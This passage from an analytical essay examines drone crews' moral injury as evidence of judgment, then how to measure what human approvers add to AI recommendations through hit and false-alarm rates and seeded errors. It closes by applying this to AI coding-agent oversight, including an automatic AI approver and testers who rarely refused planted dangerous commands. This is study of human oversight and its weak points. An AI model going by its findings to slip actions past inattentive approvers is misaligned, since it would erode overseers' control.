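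The figure of 4.3 percent, or 47 people, comes from Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*. They compare it with rates of 10 to 18 percent among military personnel returning from deployment. Only 49 percent of the operators they approached took part, and some may have played down their symptoms because they feared the survey wasn't anonymous. A quarter had deployed to combat before joining the drone programme. The survey didn't ask which traumatic events people had experienced, so it can't show that a drone strike caused anyone's symptoms.

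The later figure of 6.15 percent comes from *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019), which used newer criteria and included only people who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time. The figure therefore doesn't show that the problem grew.

Xue and colleagues give a higher figure in their review, 8.2 percent for US Army drone operators. They cite Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, but that study doesn't contain the figure. Nelson and colleagues found that 93 of 2,856 operators received a PTSD diagnosis, or 3.26 percent, compared with 6.87 percent of other enlisted soldiers. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and time since deployment, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was still 34 percent lower.

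Even the correct figure may miss cases. The operators were 35 percent less likely than other soldiers to be screened for PTSD, and those who were screened had about the same scores as other soldiers, after adjustment. The study followed people for only two and a half years on average, and 42 percent of the operators had never been on a combat deployment. It also didn't separate crews who could fire missiles from crews who could only watch, so it offers little evidence about the people who carry out strikes. Xue and colleagues cite it to support the claim that strike crews feel more guilt than surveillance crews, but Nelson and colleagues didn't measure guilt or compare the two groups.

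The UK survey, *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, found no cases of probable PTSD, but 30 percent of respondents had milder symptoms of PTSD, 20 percent had at least moderate symptoms of depression, and 41 percent reported potentially hazardous drinking. Seventy percent said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. The work-related problems respondents mentioned most often were the timing of the work and shift patterns, so it would be a mistake to read all these results as distress about killing.

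Comparisons between drone operators and pilots who fly in their aircraft also depend on the method. *Drone Personnel* (2017) describes one survey in which 5 percent of drone operators and 1 percent of other aircrew were at high risk of PTSD, and a study of medical records that found no significant difference. Records include only people who went to a doctor, and Woolley notes that aircrew have a strong reason not to go, because a doctor can stop them flying. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 41 drone operators in Israel, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels that suggest a disorder, but such a small sample shows little about rare conditions.

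There is no reliable rate of moral injury among drone crews. Woolley cites a study of 90 US Marines which suggested that moral injury could be five times as common as PTSD, and uses that ratio to estimate that 40 to 60 percent of British and Australian service members might have it. This estimate is very shaky because Marines on the ground face both danger and moral conflict, whereas drone crews face mostly moral conflict, so there's no reason to expect the same ratio.

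### What crews react to

Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer who interviewed drone crews, found that about 74 percent of pilots had an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Their previous jobs and combat deployments made little difference.

Other researchers interviewed 74 US crew members to find out which strikes led to negative reactions. They considered several factors, including how many strikes a person had taken part in, how familiar the target was and how sharp the video was, but only two mattered. People who had seen civilian casualties were 1.91 times as likely to react negatively, and people who had seen collateral damage to something other than people were 1.94 times as likely.

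The first result suggests that crews care about who dies, but the second makes that less clear. If crews reacted in proportion to the moral seriousness of the harm, a dead civilian should affect them far more than a wrecked building. Perhaps they were upset that a strike had gone wrong, whatever it hit. The sample was also too small to settle this, since either true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.3.

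The 2019 study of 715 personnel also found that people were more likely to have symptoms of PTSD if they felt they shared responsibility for the injury or death of bystanders. They were also more likely to have symptoms if they had watched enemy forces kill civilians, a situation in which the crew had not decided to harm anyone.

In August 2026, Air Force psychologists presented *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of moral injury itself based on answers from about 370 people on active duty in the drone programme. The questionnaire covered 16 kinds of remote combat experience, which the researchers grouped by whether they involved friendly forces, enemy forces, non-combatants, violent acts, weapons or a sense of responsibility. Participants also completed the Moral Injury Events Scale, which separately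 scores wrongs they had witnessed, wrongs they had committed and betrayal, and rated the support they got from colleagues and leaders.

Events involving non-combatants and events that evoked a sense of responsibility were most strongly linked to moral injury, most clearly to witnessing scores. Combat experiences were about twice as strongly linked to moral injury as social support was. Support still seemed to matter, particularly support from leaders, which was linked mainly to betrayal scores.

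The analysis can't show what caused what. An operator who already feels guilty may look back on a strike and feel more responsible for it. The questionnaires also overlap, because someone who reports seeing civilians die will probably also report witnessing something wrong, which the scale counts towards moral injury. Colon Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that people with the worst experiences may have been more likely to leave, in which case the survey would have missed them.

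The British interviews better illustrate how an operator can be distressed by a strike and still think it was right. Lee described them to Brookman-Byrne (2020), in *‘There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies’*. Nearly everyone Lee spoke to thought the work affected the crews. Only a handful claimed to be unaffected, and the spouses of two of them laughed at the claim. But nobody said they regretted a particular strike or would take it back. One mission intelligence coordinator, who had received mental health treatment, would help to kill again tomorrow to protect troops or civilians.

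An operator called Jamie was involved in the unintended killing of four civilians in Afghanistan in 2011. Killing never became normal for Jamie, but Jamie stayed in the job. Jake, a sensor operator, couldn't carry out another strike after his first, which blew off a Taliban fighter's lower leg.

### The case for inferring judgment from injury

The argument that moral injury is evidence of moral judgment rests on the plausible premise that people are not morally injured by acts they are morally indifferent to. Someone who feels guilty about a child's death must think that the child's life mattered. An operator who saw the people on the screen only as blobs would not feel guilty about their deaths.

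The guilt can also show that operators judge a strike by their own standards rather than simply adopting the commander's or the lawyer's view of it. According to *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, people may feel that they violated their moral beliefs even when they followed the rules of engagement.

So guilt is good evidence that an operator can recognise moral reasons, which is part of what Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility. It is also some evidence for the fifth condition, that operators regard the decision as their own, because people rarely feel guilty about something they think was entirely someone else's doing. But they may have started to see the decision as their own only afterwards. A sensor operator might think of a strike as the commander's decision until they see a wounded man come out of the house carrying a toddler.

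Guilt is much weaker evidence of whether the operator weighed those reasons in time, or whether different facts would have changed the decision. Campo has better, though limited, evidence. He found 22 cases in which pilots had clearance to fire but didn't, because they thought the situation didn't call for it or the strike would do too much collateral damage, according to C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015). These pilots acted on a moral reason when it could still save someone. The cases rest on the pilots' own accounts, and nobody can say how common such refusals were without knowing how many strikes the same pilots carried out.

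### Guilt without a decision

People can suffer moral injury over harm they had no power to prevent. *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019) quotes a British sensor operator known as Simmo, who recalled watching a prisoner's beheading while "being powerless to do anything about it". Police officers who investigate online child sexual abuse also repeatedly watch terrible acts they had no part in. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a project on moral injury among these officers that began with Lee's data from Reaper crews.

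Surgeons make their own decisions, but they do not decide to harm people. *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons* (Ryu, Martin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 20 surgeons who had served in combat zones. Horrific injuries and having to treat children distressed them, and some second-guessed their own decisions. They also struggled with a lack of resources and with rules that forced them to transfer civilian patients.

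Even people who did cause a death may have done nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel much worse than any onlooker, and most people would think less of him if he didn't. His feelings show he is decent, but he never decided to hit the child. Jamie's distress over the four civilians may be similar, and we can learn little from it about how carefully anyone examined the scene before the strike.

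Distress can also come from a judgment that had no effect. Acampora and colleagues describe an older idea, "moral distress", which Andrew Jameton introduced to explain what nurses felt when managers or institutions stopped them from doing what they knew was right. An operator who objected to a strike and then saw it go ahead could feel the same. That operator exercised judgment, but the arrangement failed the fourth condition because the refusal made no difference. Distress at betrayal by commanders is different, since it may reflect a judgment about the commanders rather than the strike.

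Careless crews may suffer more moral injury than careful ones because they kill bystanders more often. Suppose two squadrons each carry out 100 strikes, and the careful one kills bystanders in 2 of them and the careless one in 10. Suppose also that moral injury follows 80 percent of the strikes that kill bystanders in the careful squadron, but only 40 percent in the careless one, where people care less. The careful squadron then has moral injury after 1.6 strikes on average and the careless one after 4. Anyone who treated guilt as a sign of good judgment would wrongly conclude that the careless squadron had better judgment.

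This example is invented, but it draws on the surveys, which suggest that harm to bystanders is particularly distressing. A crew that looks more carefully, waits longer and refuses more bad strikes will have fewer bystander deaths to remember.

### What high, low and falling distress can mean

When distress is high, an assessor should look for its causes by asking crew members, in confidence, which events trouble them and what they could have done differently. If they objected to a strike and somebody overruled them, the problem is their lack of freedom to refuse. If they saw a child only after the missile hit, the problem may be the camera or the time they had to look. Distress about an enemy's atrocity or exhaustion from night shifts is little evidence of how the crew approves strikes. In another study, ten British Reaper crew members blamed their moral injury on poor psychological training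 and intense scrutiny, among other things.

Distress can also make later judgments worse. In the 2014 survey by Chappelle and colleagues, 77 percent of operators who met the symptom criteria for PTSD had at least moderate trouble concentrating, compared with 12 percent of the others. An operator who suffers because a strike killed a child may therefore be more likely to overlook a child before the next strike.

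Low distress has at least three possible explanations, the first of which is justified confidence. One British operator told Lee that he doesn't take life easily, but feels "secure" that killing an insurgent may save another soldier. Someone who has examined the evidence, refused doubtful strikes and believes the rest protect people may have little to feel guilty about.

Operators may also become numb to killing. Nige, a British operator, said that killing became "very, very normal" over time, and only later thought critically about that. Nelson and colleagues think it plausible that repeated exposure to killing on a screen reduces its emotional effect, but they had no data to test this.

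The third is selection. Armed forces may choose people who cope well, and people who don't may leave. Jake's squadron would look calmer without him, even if nobody else had changed. Operators may also hide symptoms to protect their careers.

Woolley argues that an absence of moral injury in the RAF could be a sign of a serious cultural problem. That absence is a reasonable prompt to investigate, especially after a strike that killed civilians. But it would be a poor standard for judging a unit, because a squadron that had killed nobody by mistake might have no moral injury either. To distinguish confidence from numbness, an assessor could ask operators to describe a lawful strike they would refuse. Someone like the "secure" operator should be able to answer. Interviewing people who have left also helps.

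Falling distress is just as ambiguous. The share of US Air Force operators who scored 50 or more on the PTSD checklist fell from 5 percent in the 2010 survey to 1.6 percent in the later one. The more widely quoted figure for the later survey, 4.3 percent, uses a different count, so comparing it with the earlier 5 percent hides most of the fall. Chappelle and colleagues suggest that better care may have helped, since the Air Force had put psychologists with high-level security clearances into drone units. But the earlier survey was in person and the later one was online, and different people may have responded.

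If distress falls after a unit introduces new targeting software, the software may have helped crews avoid killing civilians, or it may have made operators feel less responsible, as happened to the Belgian cadets. The assessor should check whether civilian deaths also fell and whether crews still question targets as often. If deaths stayed the same and objections became rarer, operators are probably less distressed because they feel less responsible.

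Better research could separate the effect of deciding from the effect of watching. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that the final draft of a US defence bill ordered the Pentagon to study PTSD, moral injury and burnout among drone operators and analysts. The results would be due within a year of the bill becoming law. The anthropologist Georgia Butcher told DefenseScoop that communications staff may have no part in a strike decision but still watch the same video. If pilots felt more guilt than those staff after the same strike, the difference would probably come from having helped to carry it out. To learn about judgment, the researchers would also need to ask about strikes the pilots refused.

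### Whether less distress means less restraint

Operators who know that a bad strike will haunt them have a selfish reason to be careful as well as a moral one. Software that spares them the distress might remove the selfish reason. Enemark argues that the risk of moral injury is an ethical reason to limit drone violence, because operators are among its potential victims. He also suggests that reluctance to do such work may have contributed to a shortage of American drone crews, and that a shortage limits how many strikes a government can carry out. If so, software that made the job less painful, or reduced the number of people needed to do it, would weaken that limit.

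The evidence that distress restrains individual operators is weak. The ladybug experiment couldn't show whether feeling bad made people kill less, and the Belgian cadets' decisions were no worse when they felt less responsible. Neither experiment involved killing a person or living with it for years afterward.

Distress can also stop an operator from firing when a strike would be justified. After his first strike, Jake could not have killed anyone, even a fighter about to murder a prisoner, so he would have failed the counterfactual test. Dread of guilt can also lead an operator who has watched soldiers on his own side die to fire too soon, to avoid seeing it again.

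Keeping operators miserable in the hope of making them careful would be cruel, and the evidence doesn't show that it works. Treatment after a strike and support from a leader who takes crews' doubts seriously can reduce distress while leaving the facts available for the next decision. An armed force could also reduce distress by turning off the camera before impact, replacing people on the screen with symbols, or dividing a strike among so many staff that nobody feels it was theirs, but these measures hide what a strike does or who is responsible for it. A crew that never sees the aftermath can't learn that the "adolescent" was a small child, and may make the same mistake again.

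The two versions of the pickup truck request can be used to test any such change. If operators sleep better and still refuse to fire when a child climbs into the cab, the change has not put the child at greater risk, but if they begin to approve that strike, it has removed a restraint that protected the child.

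## How to measure and improve what the human approver adds

An operator's distress is weak evidence of judgment, so an assessor needs to test decisions directly. The easiest figure to get is the override rate, the share of a machine's recommendations that the human rejects or changes. *Human review*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advises organisations to log every override of an AI decision and the reason for it. Logging is sensible, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer decides well.

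A test can also show that an approval system works without measuring the approver's judgment. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a test of software that stops a robot from doing anything risky until a person approves. The software blocked every unapproved high-risk request, but no person took part. The researchers generated the approvals at random, a limit they acknowledged, so the result doesn't tell us whether a person would approve the right requests.

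### Two reviewers who each override 85 recommendations

Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer examines them carefully and rejects 85, including 40 of the wrong ones and 45 good ones. Another also rejects 85 but picks them at random, and so catches only 8 or 9 of the wrong ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes these reviewers by two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good ones they reject.

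| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 100 | 40 | 8.5 |
| Good recommendations rejected, out of 900 | 45 | 76.5 |
| Override rate | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Hit rate | 40% | 8.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 8.5% |
| Share of approved recommendations that are wrong | 6.6% | 10% |

The random reviewer stops a few bad strikes, but a commander could stop as many by discarding 85 files unread. Discarding them would do more good than harm only if a mistaken strike were more than nine times as bad as a correct one is good. In that case, nobody should act on software that is right 90 percent of the time, with or without this reviewer. The careful reviewer's approvals are right 93.4 percent of the time, so acting on them does more good than harm if a mistaken strike is up to about 14 times as bad as a correct one is good.

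*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, *d′*, and a measure of how reluctant the reviewer is to object, *c*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.64. A reviewer who can't tell wrong recommendations from good ones has a *d′* of zero, while the careful reviewer has a *d′* of 1.39.

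An assessor needs both rates because anyone can raise the hit rate by objecting more often. Suppose a lecture on automation bias makes the careful reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. With *d′* still at 1.39, the reviewer could now catch 70 of the wrong recommendations, but would also reject about 174 good ones. The lecture would have reduced automation bias by increasing algorithm aversion. The reviewer would stop 30 more bad strikes but also about 129 more good ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on the stakes.

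The override rate also depends on how good the machine is. If the software improved until only 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the careful reviewer would override about 57 instead of 85 without becoming less careful. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

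### Planting known errors

To calculate a hit rate, the assessor must know which recommendations were wrong. Strike records rarely show this, so the assessor has to insert known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real or simulated recommendations.

For years, airport X-ray systems have inserted images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and recorded whether the screener notices. American clinical laboratories must similarly process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

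The airport data give some idea of how many seeds a test needs. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Roughly comparing screeners required about 100 projected threats per person. A score that affects someone's job should be more reliable, and that required 214 on average. A targeting officer who reviews 30 files a day, 3 percent of them seeded, would need more than five months to see 100 seeds.

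Short tests can easily mislead. A reviewer whose true catch rate is *q* will miss *n* planted errors in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 20 planted errors, that probability is 5 percent when *q* is about 14 percent, so a reviewer who catches none of them might still catch up to about one wrong recommendation in seven. The reviewer would have to miss 59 in a row to lower that limit to 5 percent. Likewise, a reviewer who catches all 20 might have a true rate of only 86 percent. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent, while catching 40 of 100 narrows the range to between 30 and 50 percent.

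An assessor who wants to judge the whole arrangement can pool the results of ten reviewers with ten seeds each, but the pooled figure could hide one reviewer who catches nothing.

The seeded bad cases need to be mixed with good ones, including some that look suspicious. For every truck with a child in the cab, there should be one with a rolled-up blanket in the cab. The airport system recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who stopped every bag would have looked perfect in its records, and Buser and colleagues could not calculate how often screeners raised false alarms.

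Some of the errors planted to test the approver should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. All seven that they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People might do better than these programs, but a human approver can easily overlook a clinic that is missing from the list of nearby buildings, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

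The assessor should also give the same cases to rested reviewers with plenty of time and no machine advice. If they miss the child too, the seed is too hard or the picture is too poor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a cue is available to a system's overseers from whether they can detect it. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the seeds without the software's advice but only 40 percent with it, the advice is probably making them miss seeds.

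Planting false targets in a live strike queue would be reckless, since a reviewer who missed one could approve a strike that kills people. An airport that projects a fake gun into the image of a bag can tell the screener at once that the gun was fake and show the bag again without it. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may still wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projected threat. Strike tests should use recorded missions, replayed on the crew's usual equipment at the usual hour and with the usual number of files waiting. The assessor should record how long each decision takes and the reviewer's stated reason for it.

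### Planting moral errors

A reviewer could catch every mislabelled building and still approve strikes that kill too many people. Some of the planted test cases should therefore present accurate facts but recommend a strike that the reviewer ought to refuse.

For example, the software correctly determines that a man is a courier for an armed group, that he is at a wedding, and that a strike would kill 12 guests. It recommends firing tonight, although he is due to drive home alone tomorrow and waiting would have no downside. In the matching case, where the recommendation to fire is good, the same courier is already alone on the road.

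Test cases planted to check moral judgment need an answer key, which is harder to write than one for factual questions. A military lawyer, an experienced commander and someone who has investigated civilian deaths could judge each case separately before the test. Cases on which they agree can count towards the score. The others are still worth showing to reviewers, because the reasons reviewers give may reveal what they notice, but an assessor shouldn't mark anyone wrong for an answer the experts dispute.

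The assessor can also gradually increase the number of guests in the case, from none to one, then three, then twelve. The number at which the reviewer refuses should change if a commander about to order a massacre replaces the courier, but not because the software displays its recommendation in green.

A refusal can be right for the wrong reason. An officer who refuses the wedding strike because of cloud cover has stopped a bad strike, but would presumably approve it on a clear night. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers and counted a rejection as a "right-reason hit" only when the model named the criterion that the recommendation had violated. The same scoring would work for human approvers.

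Some strikes are wrong even though no written rule forbids them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats refusing without a written rule as a false alarm, and recommends taking the concern to whoever has the authority to decide. That may suit an office, but it is too strict for a crew with four minutes left. The scoring should give credit for anything that delays the strike until the commander has heard the objection.

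Another useful test is whether an operator sticks to a sound refusal under pressure. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping exercises" in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. In a strike test, if the operator refuses because guests are present, the person playing the commander could falsely reply that they have already left. A careful operator would ask how the commander knows.

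### What a test leaves out

In a test, nobody dies, no soldier is shouting for help over the radio, and a refusal doesn't go in anyone's personnel file. Reviewers who suspect a test may also look harder than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate how much people catch in real work. The airport results fit this, since screeners caught 79 percent of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them, a lower rate than for projected images.

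Projected images may have been easier to spot, and earlier research found that about a third of them looked unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. An assessor should therefore replace old seeds regularly, especially the ones that everyone catches.

Real mistakes provide a separate check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track the defects in AI-generated work and whether people found them during review or only later. An armed force could do the same for every strike that turned out to be a mistake. This would still reveal little about false alarms, in which a crew wrongly spares a valid target, because the force seldom learns whether a person who was spared was one.

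### Recording a view before seeing the advice

One remedy for reviewers who see the software's answer first is to make them record their own view before they see it. This is a kind of "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people so that they think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that, compared with simple explanations, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI but didn't eliminate it. People found the more effective designs less acceptable, and people who already enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

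*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a less encouraging experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of psychiatric violence, and three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. This task resembles targeting more than most laboratory tasks do, because both involve judging whether a particular person is dangerous.

Another risk is that approvers stick to their own judgment when the AI is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people kept their own 80 percent of the time if the AI was wrong, but switched only 34 percent of the time if it was right.

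The second failure did far more damage because the AI was usually right. In every 1,000 cases, the AI was right and the person had been wrong in about 210, and people kept their wrong answer in about 139 of those. The AI was wrong and the person had been right in about 130, and people gave in to the AI in about 26 of those. Rejecting the AI's correct answers therefore caused about five times as many mistakes as accepting its wrong ones. A remedy that only makes people harder to persuade would have made their decisions worse on balance. Berger and colleagues did not test whether recording a view first made people more stubborn, but people probably find it harder to abandon an answer they have written down.

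In a strike, an operator who sticks to "hold fire" against good advice may lose a target, but one who sticks to "fire" after the software has flagged a child may kill the child. The system could therefore let an operator switch to holding fire with one click, but require someone else to take a fresh look before a switch to firing.

### Source data, explanations and pauses

Reviewers can correct an error only if they have a way to check for it. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023) argues that if reviewers see only the data the AI used, their review may not be meaningful. A targeting reviewer should be able to open the original footage, see the date of every image and search sources that the software never used. Photographs of pupils in Minab had been online for years, but reviewers could use them to protect the school only if they looked for them.

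Small differences in effort matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when the correction took extra effort. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written justification, the software pushes people towards approval. Asking for one sentence of reasons for either decision would make the effort more equal and give the assessor a record of the approver's reasoning.

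Explanations don't always help people catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Other research found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In the pickup truck case, the crew can't check an explanation like "93 percent match, based on vehicle features." Two frames side by side, with the same dent in the door circled in each, would let them judge the match in seconds.

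A forced pause gives reviewers time but doesn't guarantee that they use it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which asking people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance. It also warns that too much disruption raises mental load and can lower performance. Spending ten seconds answering "what would make this the wrong truck?" is probably more useful than spending thirty watching a greyed-out button. On an urgent strike, those seconds also reduce the time left for judgment.

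### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each independently caught 40 percent of wrong recommendations, and either could stop a strike, together they would catch 64 percent. The false-alarm rate would rise from 5 percent with one reviewer to nearly 10 percent with two. In practice they would catch less than 64 percent of wrong recommendations, because reviewers tend to miss the same cases.

Two reviewers may also rely on each other. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a filing cited court cases that didn't exist. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later threw out. A second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer.

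Accuracy also depends on how the human and AI judgments are combined. Berger and colleagues tested having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagreed. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But the tie-breakers rejected wrong AI judgments only 47 percent of the time, while 80 percent of people kept their own correct answer when advised by the AI.

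Here too, reducing one bias increases the other. A tie-breaker recovers much of the good advice that a stubborn first reviewer would have ignored, but also lets through more of the machine's mistakes. That is worthwhile for detecting deepfakes, where both kinds of error are about equally harmful. It is dangerous for strikes, because a second officer who sides with the software could overrule the one person who saw the child. Disagreement should stop the strike until someone has resolved the specific doubt.

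### Training and fewer cases

Practice on realistic cases with immediate feedback seems more promising than lectures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases in which the machine is known to be wrong. Trainees also need cases in which the machine is right but they are likely to doubt it, or they may learn only to say no. The effects of training may wear off. The same work cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back, so a unit should repeat its seeded test some months after any training.

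Workload limits what training can achieve. *Newsletter 19* (2018) from CASRA, a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which busy airport screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes and then fell faster. European rules limit a stretch of X-ray screening to 20 minutes, although according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know little about how performance changes over time. Targeting files take longer to review than X-rays of bags, so the same limit may not suit them. A unit can find its own limit by comparing hit rates early and late in a shift.

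Sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond a certain point, extra requests use up the attention the person will need for a dangerous one.

No published test shows which combination of these changes works best for strike approvals. A unit can test a change by giving it to half its reviewers and comparing their hit and false-alarm rates with those of the other half. If both rates rise, the change may have made reviewers more suspicious without improving their ability to tell real problems from false ones.

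### When to remove the approver

A unit may try these remedies and still find, in a large enough test, that its reviewers reject wrong recommendations no more often than good ones. In that case, their approval does not help separate bad strikes from good ones, and the armed force should stop calling it human judgment.

British data protection law takes a similar view of decisions about job applicants and borrowers, though it wasn't written for weapons. The ICO treats a decision that a human "rubber-stamped" as automated. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager properly considers some candidates but clicks to reject every one the software has marked red. The red candidates' rejections count as solely automated. By the same reasoning, a targeting cell that studies houses carefully but clicks through vehicles has judged only the houses. The ICO's draft guidance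 also requires a human to assess each decision, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, so occasional spot checks would not be enough.

An approver who adds nothing on ordinary days may still be worth keeping, because they might stop the system when it recommends striking 300 hospitals in a row. But catching such failures is a different job from judging each strike, and a person could do it better without hundreds of routine approvals to click through. Baum and Laux count this role, called a human on the loop, as real oversight only if the person is prepared and able to intervene. For a ship's missile defences, moving the operator into that role and calling the system automated would be more honest than keeping a meaningless approval step.

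Removing the approver from strikes on people in farmhouses would also be honest, but it would not make those strikes acceptable. If the strikes were justified only because a person judged each one, a failed test removes that justification, and they should stop until someone can judge them. Otherwise an armed force could give its reviewers too little time, show that they add nothing, and use the result to justify removing them.

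## What this means for people who oversee AI agents

Some software companies are already removing the human approver. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, writes and runs programs on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before acting. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began switching new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans to "auto mode", in which a second AI approves or blocks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97 percent of its requests.

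Someone who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position to a drone crew. Both work through a screen, rely partly on a machine's description, and affect people they may never meet. The same five conditions therefore apply: seeing the facts that matter, having time to weigh them, checking the machine's advice, being free to refuse, and regarding the decision as one's own.

### How often people say yes

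A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are for harmless routine commands. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a rate of 93 percent. Refusals may have become rarer because the agent improved or because users paid less attention.

Users are much more willing to reject a plan than a permission request, and they turn down 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, whereas a permission request may be a line of code that interrupts someone who has already answered dozens of requests that day. People apparently do say no when they understand what they are being asked. But the 39 percent includes much more than objections to harm, since a user may reject a plan just because they want a different design.

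Many users arrange not to be asked for approval. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder took a less favourable view of the same data, writing that experienced users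 "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate was nearly double that of new users, but they still let more than 90 percent of turns run uninterrupted.

The interruptions are better evidence of attention than of moral judgment, because most of the reasons for them concern getting the work done. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or correct it, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Some corrections may have prevented damage. In another 17 percent, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

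### What 1,053 testers caught

To test whether human approvers catch dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

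| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that putting a human approver behind auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 percent to only 89.6 percent. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them. They would have stopped about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the software's, but they mostly caught commands that the software had already caught.

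Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Unless the commands were timed at random, the testers who saw them late may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate, so we can only roughly estimate the testers' sensitivity (*d′*). If they refused safe commands about as often as ordinary users refuse requests (3 percent of the time), their sensitivity was about 0.8 overall and 0.2 after 50 requests, compared with 1.39 for the careful reviewer in the earlier example.

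Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at stake might look harder. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

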